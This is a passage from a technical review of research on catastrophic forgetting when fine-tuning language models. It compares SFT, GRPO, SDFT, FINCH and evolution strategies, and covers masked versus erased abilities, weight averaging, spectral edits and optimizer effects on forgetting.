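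The total length of the update may not explain the difference in forgetting. Two passes through the 4,046 training examples take about 126 steps at the high-rate run's batch size of 64, and about 506 at the low-rate run's batch size of 16. AdamW typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in each step. Ignoring the learning rate schedule, which had the same shape in both runs, each weight could move by up to about 0.0063 in total in the high-rate run and up to about 0.0051 in the low-rate run. These limits are similar, although the high-rate run, which damaged the model, took steps five times larger.

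These are limits on movement, so the actual distances could differ more. But the norms that Joshi and colleagues tracked during training did not differ noticeably between settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and settings that didn't. The loss on the new task didn't indicate forgetting either. They mention the norm result only briefly, without figures, but it covers the ordinary update norm, which was missing from the table of predictors in *RL's Razor*. It suggests that step size can matter a lot even when total distance doesn't distinguish runs with catastrophic forgetting from runs without it.

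The learning rate also mattered when the model learned two tasks in sequence. After SFT on chemistry and then on tool use, both at a rate of 0.00005, the model scored 64.3% on tool use but had lost most of what it had learned about chemistry. Reducing the rate to 0.00001 and the batch size from 32 to 16 in the tool use stage let the model learn both tasks, with retention about as good as SDFT's. With suitable settings, the model also learned chemistry, tool use and law in sequence through SFT without catastrophic forgetting.

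### SFT against GRPO on Llama models

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of Chen's comparisons between SFT and GRPO. The models learned either to answer general knowledge questions or to follow instructions precisely. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, followed by the change in average score on five other tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, settings based on Chen's | SFT, lower rate and smaller batch | GRPO |
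|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On the knowledge task with the 8-billion-parameter model, where Chen's group had found the most forgetting from SFT, the new settings eliminated the forgetting and improved learning. In the other three cases, they prevented most of the forgetting, but GRPO still led to more learning with similar retention when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to follow instructions, and it caused less forgetting in both experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model.

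As far as Joshi and colleagues could reconstruct the original settings, the learning rate for GRPO was 0.000005, and the rate for SFT was 10 times higher with the larger model and 20 times higher with the smaller one. With such a large gap, the original comparison can't show that the source of the answers caused the difference in forgetting, though equal rates wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since different methods need different learning rates. The new comparison has the opposite weakness, because they looked for better settings for SFT but ran GRPO with only one configuration per experiment.

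### Choosing settings for both gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues proposed choosing the settings with the highest sum of gain and retention, so that the comparison would favour neither method. They chose settings on one set of questions and reported results on another. They also tried choosing the settings with the largest gain among those that lost no more than a fixed amount of older ability.

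They applied both rules to Qwen2.5 7B on chemistry, tool use and questions from the American bar exam. SFT did about as well as SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT did better on the bar exam questions under both rules.

| Rule, for law questions | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of gain and retention | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| Largest gain with a loss of at most 3 points | 7.3 | at most 3 | 18.5 | at most 3 |

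Under the first rule, training on law lowered the SFT model's mathematics score by about 19 points and the SDFT model's by only about 2. Both models lost about 23 points in instruction following. So choosing settings carefully did not remove SFT's trade-off on every task.

SDFT was also less sensitive to the settings. The researchers defined mild forgetting as a loss of more than 2 points and catastrophic forgetting as a loss of more than 12. On all three tasks, SDFT had a wider range of learning rates between the two. At still higher rates, it usually lost less than SFT. This matters because engineers often don't have tests for every ability they want to keep. But SDFT also forgot more when the researchers chose its settings for gain alone, and it took about 1.9 times as much computation as SFT.

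Joshi and colleagues searched for good SFT settings using four training runs per task instead of 21. They started with the smallest batch size and a middling learning rate, then tried lower rates if the model lost more than 2 points of older ability and higher rates otherwise. The search found the best settings for chemistry and tool use. For law, it found settings that scored 2.7 points below the best combined score.

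The tool use test had only 97 items, too few to set some aside, so Joshi and colleagues used the same items to choose the settings and to report the results. This could make the chosen models look better than they are. The other tasks had separate test questions, although many of the law questions were rewordings of training questions.

### What the reply refutes

These experiments show that SFT can make large gains from off-policy data, meaning answers the model didn't generate itself, without catastrophic forgetting. The same model, data and objective produced either a loss of 33 points or no loss, depending on the learning rate and batch size, so off-policy data alone isn't sufficient to cause such forgetting.

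Joshi and colleagues didn't measure KL divergence, so their results don't test the main prediction of *RL's Razor* or show whether the models trained at low learning rates forgot less because their outputs stayed closer to the original model's. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that KL divergence predicted forgetting across the settings, so a low learning rate could be another way of keeping the divergence small. Measuring KL divergence in Joshi's high-rate and low-rate runs would test this directly. If the runs had equal divergences but very different amounts of forgetting, that would be strong evidence against KL divergence as a general predictor.

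The frontiers in *RL's Razor* also remain valid as measurements. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batch sizes from 16 to 128, and still found a steeper trade-off for SFT than for GRPO. Those ranges include the settings that worked well for Joshi and colleagues on tool use. Joshi and colleagues used a larger Qwen model and didn't repeat the comparison. But they had difficulty reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the later SDFT paper, even when they chose settings for gain alone, and they don't know why.

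### When a low learning rate is not enough

Jiacheng Lin and colleagues had already argued for lower learning rates in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026). Joshi and colleagues report that Lin's team found smaller rates can reduce the damage to general abilities while keeping new-task performance comparable. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), Prashant, Zhu and colleagues tested this advice on material that the original models knew little about and found that it often had serious drawbacks.

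Their three tasks were learning facts about 200 invented authors, chemistry, and following instructions in Galician, a language with relatively little text for pretraining. For the low-rate version of SFT, they used the highest learning rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points on validation tests. They compared it with ordinary SFT, tuned for new-task performance, and with FINCH, their own schedule, which adjusts the learning rate during training. Each cell in the table gives the new-task score, followed by the average change on four general tests. The Galician score measures how often a judge preferred the tuned model's language to the original's, adjusted for ties.

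| Task and model | Ordinary SFT | Low-rate SFT | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, Qwen3 4B | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Invented authors, Llama 3 8B | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3 4B | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama 3 8B | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen3 4B | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
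| Galician, Llama 3 8B | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

FINCH reduced total forgetting across the six experiments by 93% compared with ordinary SFT. Low-rate SFT reduced it by 92%, so FINCH's advantage over low-rate SFT is almost entirely that it learns the new task better. The low rate lowered the Qwen model's score by nearly 18 points on the invented authors but only about 6 on chemistry.

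The task may explain why Joshi and colleagues found that a low learning rate hurt performance so much less. A chat model has a fair chance of giving a good chemistry answer before any training, but it would be very unlikely to guess a fact about a fictional author. Learning such facts requires a large change in some outputs. On-policy methods also have trouble with these facts, because GRPO can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never gives.

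FINCH uses a low learning rate when the training loss is high and a higher one as the loss falls. Prashant and colleagues derive this from an upper bound on how much one step of plain gradient descent can raise the loss on an old task:

$$\text{rise in old loss} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. The bound is a worst-case version of the local damage formula. The length of a step is $\eta$ times the length of the gradient, and they show that the gradient can't be longer than a constant times $\sqrt{L}$. The first term then limits the effect of the old task's slope and the second limits the effect of its curvature.

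FINCH keeps the first term constant by setting the learning rate to a base rate divided by $\sqrt{L}$, up to a maximum of 0.00005. It uses a running average of the loss so that the rate doesn't jump from batch to batch. With a base rate of 0.00001, the learning rate would be 0.000005 when the average loss is 4, and 0.00002 when it has fallen to 0.25. Unfamiliar words and facts still count fully towards the loss, unlike in methods that reduce forgetting by giving difficult tokens less weight. With three such methods, the Qwen model scored only 54% to 63% on the invented authors.

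FINCH also preserved some abilities outside the four general tests. The Qwen model's score on a truthfulness test fell 13.9 points after it learned about the authors with ordinary SFT, but only 2.6 points with FINCH. Both methods made the model's stated confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, though FINCH had a smaller effect.

The theory behind FINCH is weaker than these results. Prashant and colleagues criticise Lin's theoretical argument because a lower learning rate reduces the damage per step but requires more steps. Their own bound on total forgetting also grows with the number of steps, so it doesn't guarantee less forgetting either. Since it is only an upper bound, actual forgetting could be much smaller and follow a different pattern.

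The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW. In plain gradient descent, a high loss can cause a long step because it can produce a long gradient. AdamW removes much of this effect by dividing each weight's slope by a running measure of its recent size. In a separate test with ordinary SFT, Prashant and colleagues capped the gradient's length at 0.01 instead of 1. The Qwen model still lost 8.3 points of general ability, compared with 9.6 under the original cap. Shortening every gradient by the same factor hardly changes AdamW's steps, so making them smaller requires a lower learning rate.

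## Whether lost abilities are erased or masked, 2022 to 2026

A fine-tuned model's arithmetic score can fall because the model has lost the ability to do arithmetic or because it still has the ability but no longer uses it when asked. Some of the lost answers that Harmon and colleagues counted may have come from models that still had the ability, since certain models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs.

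Researchers test for masking by trying to bring an ability back, and the tests differ in how much help they give the model. A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so any ability it brings back was still in them. Training on old examples might reteach the ability, so only unusually fast relearning suggests that it survived, as Hetherington and Seidenberg argued for small networks. Restoring some of the original weights adds information from before fine-tuning, so it can bring back an ability that the fine-tuned weights no longer contain.

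### Inferring the wrong task

A language model has to infer from a prompt which task to do. Suhas Kotha and colleagues suggested in 2024 that fine-tuning may make models lose abilities by biasing this inference towards the new task. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), they found that a different prompt could restore the lost abilities.

Suppose a prompt's wording is four times as likely in an old task as in a new one. If a model starts with equal probabilities for the two tasks, the prompt raises the old task's probability to 80%. If fine-tuning raises the new task's starting probability to 95% but leaves the model's skill at the old task unchanged, the old task's probability after the same prompt is only 17%. A prompt whose wording is 100 times as likely in the old task raises that to 84%.

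In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that scores often fall because a model gets worse at applying its knowledge to a task, which they call a decline in "task alignment", rather than because it loses the knowledge. In experiments with artificial data, they found that the first steps of training on a new task could disrupt this alignment. Brief training on a few old examples could restore it. Freezing the model's bottom layers during training also substantially improved results in four continual learning scenarios.

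### Facts that came back on their own

Palit and colleagues found clearer evidence of masking, because old facts returned while the model trained only on new ones. They pretrained a small language model on the biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, until it could recall every fact. The groups had separate sets of possible answers, such as different hometowns. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's set. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The new training data contained nothing about group A, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse. When the new answers came from both sets, recall of both groups declined slowly, without a collapse.

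To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a simpler network that stores each fact under a key,

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i ,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is unique to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. Any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. If the new facts have an error in common, correcting it therefore shifts the activations for every old fact in the same direction, with a weight of $\alpha$. The error specific to one of $n$ new facts affects that fact's own activations with a weight of only $1/n$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1,000 new facts, the shared error has 500 times the weight of the specific one.

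A shift in scores shared across questions can hide a fact without erasing it. Suppose a model answering an old question gives 5 to Paris, the correct answer, 2 to Rome, and 1 to Tokyo, a common answer among the new facts. A shift that adds 6 to the new answers puts Tokyo first with 7. Paris still beats Rome, so removing the shift restores the correct answer. But if later changes specific to this question lower the score for Paris to 1.5, Rome will win even without the shift.

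The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the network's activations to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another. At first this helps with the new facts, because the network's specific guesses about them are wrong. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, so training reverses it and old facts reappear. Without normalisation, the collapse in the simple network was permanent.

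The same explanation held in the small language model. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Higher learning rates made the temporary collapse deeper, so some of the extra forgetting other researchers have measured at high learning rates may be reversible.

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on real facts it had recalled correctly before fine-tuning. When it was fine-tuned on invented people with random employers and home cities, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When it was fine-tuned on real products and their makers, recall never recovered. A product's type partly predicts its maker, so the shared shift remained useful for the new facts and training didn't reverse it.

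However, Palit and colleagues brought back most of these old facts by editing the weights. Any matrix of weight changes is a sum of rank-one parts, each with a strength called its singular value. Removing the strongest part of the update to each matrix largely eliminated the collapse after training on either kind of new fact. Removing a random part of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when its accuracy on new facts was the same.

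This experiment covers only one pretrained model and only factual recall, but it shows that the strongest part of an update can cause most of the drop in score without causing most of the permanent damage.

### Averaging with the original model

Merging a fine-tuned model with the original, as Thede and colleagues did, can also recover lost performance. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, used the formula

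$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_1 ,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned weights, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They then tested it on five related sets, which included sketches, sculptures and photographs that an older classifier had got wrong. The table gives accuracy for the largest model they focused on.

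| Weights | ImageNet, % | Average of five related sets, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Equal average ($a = 0.5$) | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The average did better than both models on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues also tried other learning rates and training lengths, and penalising distance from the original weights, but none of these matched the best trade-off from averaging. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a model no better than chance. Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from the original model, and the models along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights are all accurate.

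These results are weak evidence of masking, because the average contains the original weights. When the researchers fine-tuned only CLIP's output layer, averaging the weights was equivalent to averaging the two models' scores. The original model was more confident on the unfamiliar images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each tended to determine the combined prediction where it was more accurate. The recovered accuracy could therefore have come from the original model even if the fine-tuned one had lost it completely. Averaging does show that the model didn't have to lose this accuracy to learn ImageNet.

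*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of early and late fine-tuning checkpoints of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to combine the varied answers of the early checkpoints with the accuracy of the later ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, averaging increased the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data.

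### Removing the weak parts of an update

Averaging shrinks every part of an update equally. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, instead keep the strong parts and delete the weak ones. They assume that the new skill is concentrated in a few strong parts, while thousands of noisy training steps leave many weak ones that can harm other abilities. Their method, DG-Hard, uses a threshold from random matrix theory. For a square matrix, it deletes every part whose singular value is below about 2.86 times the median singular value. It requires the original and fine-tuned weights, but no data or further training.

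Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, separately on each of seven tasks and gave every fine-tuned model nine other tests. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. They then compared DG-Hard with weight averaging.

| Measure | DG-Hard, % | Averaging, % |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, where scores had fallen | 80.9 | 76.3 |
| Gain kept, where scores had risen | 73.1 | 55.8 |
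| Other scores that stayed less than 3 points below the original | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| New-task score kept | 97.3 | 97.5 |

The largest loss was in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. DG-Hard recovered about 88% of this loss, and averaging recovered 92%. DG-Hard's main advantage was keeping more of the incidental gains. Averaging recovered nearly as much of the losses overall without singling out the weak parts, so these figures don't establish that the weak parts caused the losses.

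DG-Hard also restored some refusals of harmful requests. The Qwen model originally refused 96% of harmful prompts, compared with 81% after training on a common-sense task and 94.5% after the repair. The medical training raised refusals from 95% to 99.5%, but the repair lowered them to 91.5%, below the original rate.

DG-Hard removes the smaller parts of an update, while Palit's edit removes the largest. If an update had parts with singular values of 10, 4, 1, 1 and 0.8, DG-Hard would keep the first two, while Palit's edit would delete only the first. Both edits restored old abilities, but Palit and colleagues had taught a model new facts that pushed its answers in a common direction, while Abro and Tahir had trained on whole tasks. No single part of the update's spectrum seems to cause forgetting in every case.

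### Repairs from a side network

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that corrects the model's final activations. A gate adjusts the strength of the correction based on the prompt, so that prompts from the new task mostly bypass it.

To avoid training a side network for every fine-tuned model, Tang and colleagues trained one for each of nine models with the same starting weights. They then trained another network to generate a model's side network from the changes fine-tuning had made to its activations. Generating one for a new model requires 150 general prompts, without answers, and no further training.

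They tested the method on models fine-tuned for three other tasks: contract clauses, voice commands and reading comprehension. Fine-tuning lowered the average score of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 15 general tests to about 82% of the original. The repair raised it to 93.4%, recovering roughly three-fifths of the loss, while the models kept 99.5% of their new-task performance. Recovery varied between tests. After training on voice commands, the Qwen model's score on a mathematics test fell from 39.3% to zero, and the repair raised it to 35.8%. Its score on a programming test fell from 63.8% to zero and recovered to only 23.2%.

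This is poor evidence that the abilities had merely been masked. Tang and colleagues trained the original nine side networks on general questions with correct answers, which could have taught the models something new. Training on reading comprehension barely changed the Qwen model's average general score, from 63.3 to 63.1, but the repair raised it to 66.7. When all the Qwen models received the same side network, the average was only 2.24 points lower than with the full method, which gained about 7 points in total, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what a particular model had lost.

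### Damage to the words a model stops seeing

Some lost abilities have proved much harder to recover. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained English-language and multilingual models on Korean text and measured how much their loss rose on English and code. They traced much of this rise to the output embeddings, a matrix with one row of weights for each token. The model scores a token by multiplying that token's row $w_t$ by $h$, a list of activations that represents the preceding text.

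Han and colleagues froze the output weights with the smallest gradients, which were mostly in the rows for tokens that are rare in Korean text. This reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five settings, and the models learned Korean at least as well. Freezing the same number of weights between the input and output embeddings reduced forgetting by only 0.4% to 12.3%. These experiments directly test what caused the damage, whereas measuring how far each weight moved would show only a correlation.

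The slope of the loss for a token's row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - y_t)\,h ,$$

where $p_t$ is the token's predicted probability, and $y_t$ is 1 if it is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. An English token that never appears in the Korean text always has $y_t = 0$, so every step makes it slightly less probable. These slopes are tiny, but they consistently point in a similar direction.

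AdamW enlarges the resulting steps because it divides a running average of each weight's slope by $\sqrt{v} + \epsilon$. Here $\sqrt{v}$ is the slope's typical recent size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the slope keeps the same sign, its average is about as large as $\sqrt{v}$, so the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate even when the slope is small.

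Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone. For a weight with a steady slope of 0.00000005, this reduces the step from 83% of the learning rate to 0.05%. A weight with a slope a thousand times larger still moves by a third of the learning rate. This almost stops updates to the rows of absent tokens while letting the rows of common Korean tokens learn.

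| Model | Rise in old loss, nats | Rise with higher $\epsilon$, nats | Reduction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3 |

Across seven stable settings, the change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. The result was less reliable for Pythia 410M. In two of a larger set of six runs, the change had little benefit and the model learned less Korean.

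The method works best when the new data leave out much of the old vocabulary. On Korean instructions, it removed 30% to 43% of the forgetting in three models, but on similar English instructions it removed only 6% to 15%. Most of the damage from English instructions was in the body of the network, where the same weights also learn the new task. This may help explain why remedies work in some studies and fail in others. Freezing the bottom layers helped in Zheng's experiments, but it made both learning and forgetting worse when Han and colleagues tried it on Korean text.

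Editing the output rows after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Han and colleagues removed different amounts of the drift that the rows of absent tokens had in common. Removing all of this shared drift left forgetting about the same and made the models worse at Korean. Removing the other changes to these rows instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. Han and colleagues conclude that, as the rows drift, training also makes other changes to them that protect old abilities. An edit can therefore remove the protection along with the damage, while a higher $\epsilon$ prevents most of the drift.

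Palit and colleagues also removed a shared change, with much better results than Han and colleagues. The optimiser may explain the difference. In Palit and colleagues' simple network, plain gradient descent barely changed the output weights for old answers, so those weights could still read out the old facts once the shared change was removed. Han and colleagues used AdamW, which changed such weights a lot.

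### Running out of capacity

A network with no room for more information must lose some of what it has to store anything new. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By those estimates, a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes.

The paper compares two models of this size, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. Both then learned Spanish under the objective

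$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new}) ,$$

where the KL divergence is an average over text that the original model generated. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one had to give up English to learn Spanish, and the setting of $\lambda$ determined how much. In related tests, strong penalties prevented small or heavily trained models from reaching the target Spanish loss at all.

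If the heavily trained model had no spare capacity, the English it lost was erased, and no prompt could recover it. But the paper infers capacity from model size and length of pretraining, without measuring how much information the weights hold. Limited capacity also can't explain all the fragility of heavily trained models. Springer and colleagues found that random noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, although noise gives a model nothing new to store.

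When capacity is not the limit, the penalty acts as replay without stored data, like Robins's random inputs. Language models can generate their own text as a more realistic substitute for stored data. In one test, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add, reverse digits, sort digits and do modular addition, in sequence. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on the earlier tasks, but replaying examples it had generated eliminated the forgetting.

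In a larger test, the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B learned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that begins a document, the model generated text that resembled its pretraining data. A KL penalty on this text almost completely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on public text from another model's pretraining data. But ordinary next-token training on that public text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model was learning a second new data set. This might also explain why general training data gave unreliable protection in Thede and colleagues' experiments.

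Replay also let small models train at high learning rates without much forgetting, which greatly reduced training time. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, so the Llama test is the main evidence that self-generated replay works in models of a practical size. Han and colleagues combined replay with a higher $\epsilon$. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, mixing in 1% of old data reduced forgetting by 28%, raising $\epsilon$ reduced it by 70%, and doing both reduced it by 80%.

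### Which losses look reversible

The facts that returned in Palit's experiments are the strongest evidence of masking, because the model recovered them without being shown them again. Abilities that come back with a different prompt must also have survived. Averaging and DG-Hard provide weaker evidence because they use the original weights. They can undo much of a loss and keep most of the new skill even if the fine-tuned weights no longer contain the old ability.

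The slow decline of individual facts looks more permanent, since removing the shared shift did not reverse it. Anything that a full network overwrites also looks more permanent. The lost abilities in Han's models are harder to classify, because a failed edit doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A model's knowledge of English could survive in the body of the network after its output rows have drifted. Brief retraining on a little English would help settle this. If the model's loss on English returned to its old level much faster than it had fallen in pretraining, most of the knowledge was probably still there.

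## Evolution strategies applied to language models, 2025 to 2026

Evolution strategies (ES), which train a model by adding random noise to its weights, can match GRPO's accuracy with updates about a hundred times as large. This makes ES a useful test of whether the size of an update by itself causes side effects. Researchers first applied ES to all the weights of billion-parameter language models in 2025, and by 2026 they disagreed about how much models trained this way forget.

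### The update rule

Each iteration of ES makes $N$ copies of the current weights, $\theta$. The program adds noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to copy $i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a list of standard normal random numbers, one per weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Every copy answers the same prompts and earns an average reward. The program subtracts the mean of these rewards from each one and divides by their standard deviation, as GRPO does for answers, to get a score $Z_i$. It then discards the copies and changes the original weights to

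$$\theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The weights move towards the noise in copies that did better than average and away from the noise in copies that did worse.

Suppose a model has two weights and only the first affects the reward. One iteration with four copies might look like this.

| Copy | Reward, % | $Z$ | Noise in weight 1 | Noise in weight 2 |
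|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +1.26 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 55 | +0.63 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 45 | −0.63 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 40 | −1.26 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The update raises the first weight by $0.79\alpha$, which improves the reward. It also raises the second by $0.25\alpha$, only because that weight's noise happened to be higher in the better copies.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the basic form of the method, which uses the raw rewards and divides the sum by $\sigma$. On average, the result is the gradient of a smoothed reward, which is the mean reward of the noisy copies. Smoothing helps because a tiny change to the weights often doesn't change which answers are right, so the unsmoothed reward may have no useful slope.

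Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported the first successful use of ES to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They used only 30 copies per iteration and set $\alpha$ to half of $\sigma$. They found that ES did better than GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On a task that rewarded concise answers, ES also changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did, as measured by KL divergence. ES needs much less memory than GRPO because it doesn't compute gradients. This could make it attractive for models that keep learning after release, but those models would also have to keep their old abilities.

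### Forgetting in a small model

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, January 2026) compared ES with GRPO on two small models, using Qiu's implementation and training each model on 200 examples per task. The table gives the best accuracy reached, in per cent.

| Task | Qwen2.5 1.5B, ES | Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | Llama 3.2 1B, ES | Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO |
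|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| School mathematics | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| Olympiad problems | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, contrary to Qiu's result. The methods were usually within about 4 points of each other, although GRPO was 22 points ahead when the Llama model learned Countdown.

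To measure forgetting, Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and tested each saved copy on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO, but with ES it eventually fell by about 10% from its best value. After about 200 iterations of ES, Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving, but the HellaSwag score continued to fall.

After 500 iterations, the norm of the ES update was about 1,000 times that of the GRPO update. GRPO had changed about 95% of the weights by less than a millionth, while ES had changed most weights by more than that. The researchers concluded that large, dense updates cause the forgetting.

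Abdi and colleagues found an association between the length of the parameter change and forgetting, but the two methods also choose their directions differently. The forgetting test covered only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one training task and one older ability. They acknowledge that a single benchmark can't capture every loss, and that results with 30 copies vary between runs.

### Four tasks in sequence

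Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ran a broader comparison of ES and GRPO. They trained Qwen3 4B on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Each task had 200 training prompts, and ES ran for 100 iterations per task with 30 copies of the model. When they trained a separate model on each task, 100 iterations of ES gave higher accuracy than GRPO on three tasks, but accuracy 6.8 points lower on chemistry. ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO.

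The table gives update lengths, measured from the original model, and accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and IFEval (a test of instruction following).

| Last task trained | Length, ES | Length, GRPO | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 87.28 | 1.00 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
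| Mathematics | 122.76 | 1.15 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 1.65 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| BoolQ | 173.00 | 1.84 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

By the end, the ES model had lost 3.7 points on MMLU and the GRPO model had gained 0.8. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The MMLU loss is better evidence because it amounts to about 520 of that test's 14,042 questions, while the IFEval changes amount to only about 12 and 7 of its 541 prompts.

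In these results, larger updates did not always do more damage. After training on Countdown, the ES model's parameters had moved 87 times as far as the GRPO model's, but both models had lost half a point on MMLU. A difference in damage appeared only as training continued.

Models trained with ES also lost more accuracy on earlier tasks in the sequence than models trained with GRPO. In three runs with the Qwen model, average Countdown accuracy with ES fell from 74.5% just after that task to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, though the final scores varied widely. With GRPO it rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO. Running ES for 300 iterations per task instead of 100 raised accuracy on single tasks but clearly increased forgetting in the sequence.

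KL divergence on the new task best predicted forgetting in Shenfeld's small network, but it would have been misleading here. After Countdown training, the average divergence on Countdown prompts was 0.21 nats for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, consistent with Qiu's finding that ES changes outputs less. But on chemistry prompts, which neither model had yet trained on, the median was 0.137 for ES and 0.012 for GRPO. Over the whole sequence, the average ratio of change on other tasks to change on the trained task was 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, with large differences between runs. A small output change on the new task is therefore weaker evidence against forgetting when the training method moves all the weights at random.

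### Direction and distance

Hoy and colleagues also moved models different distances along the ES update, the GRPO update and random directions. Moving a short distance along the GRPO direction raised accuracy on the trained task quickly, but moving further lowered it. Accuracy rose much more gradually along the ES direction.

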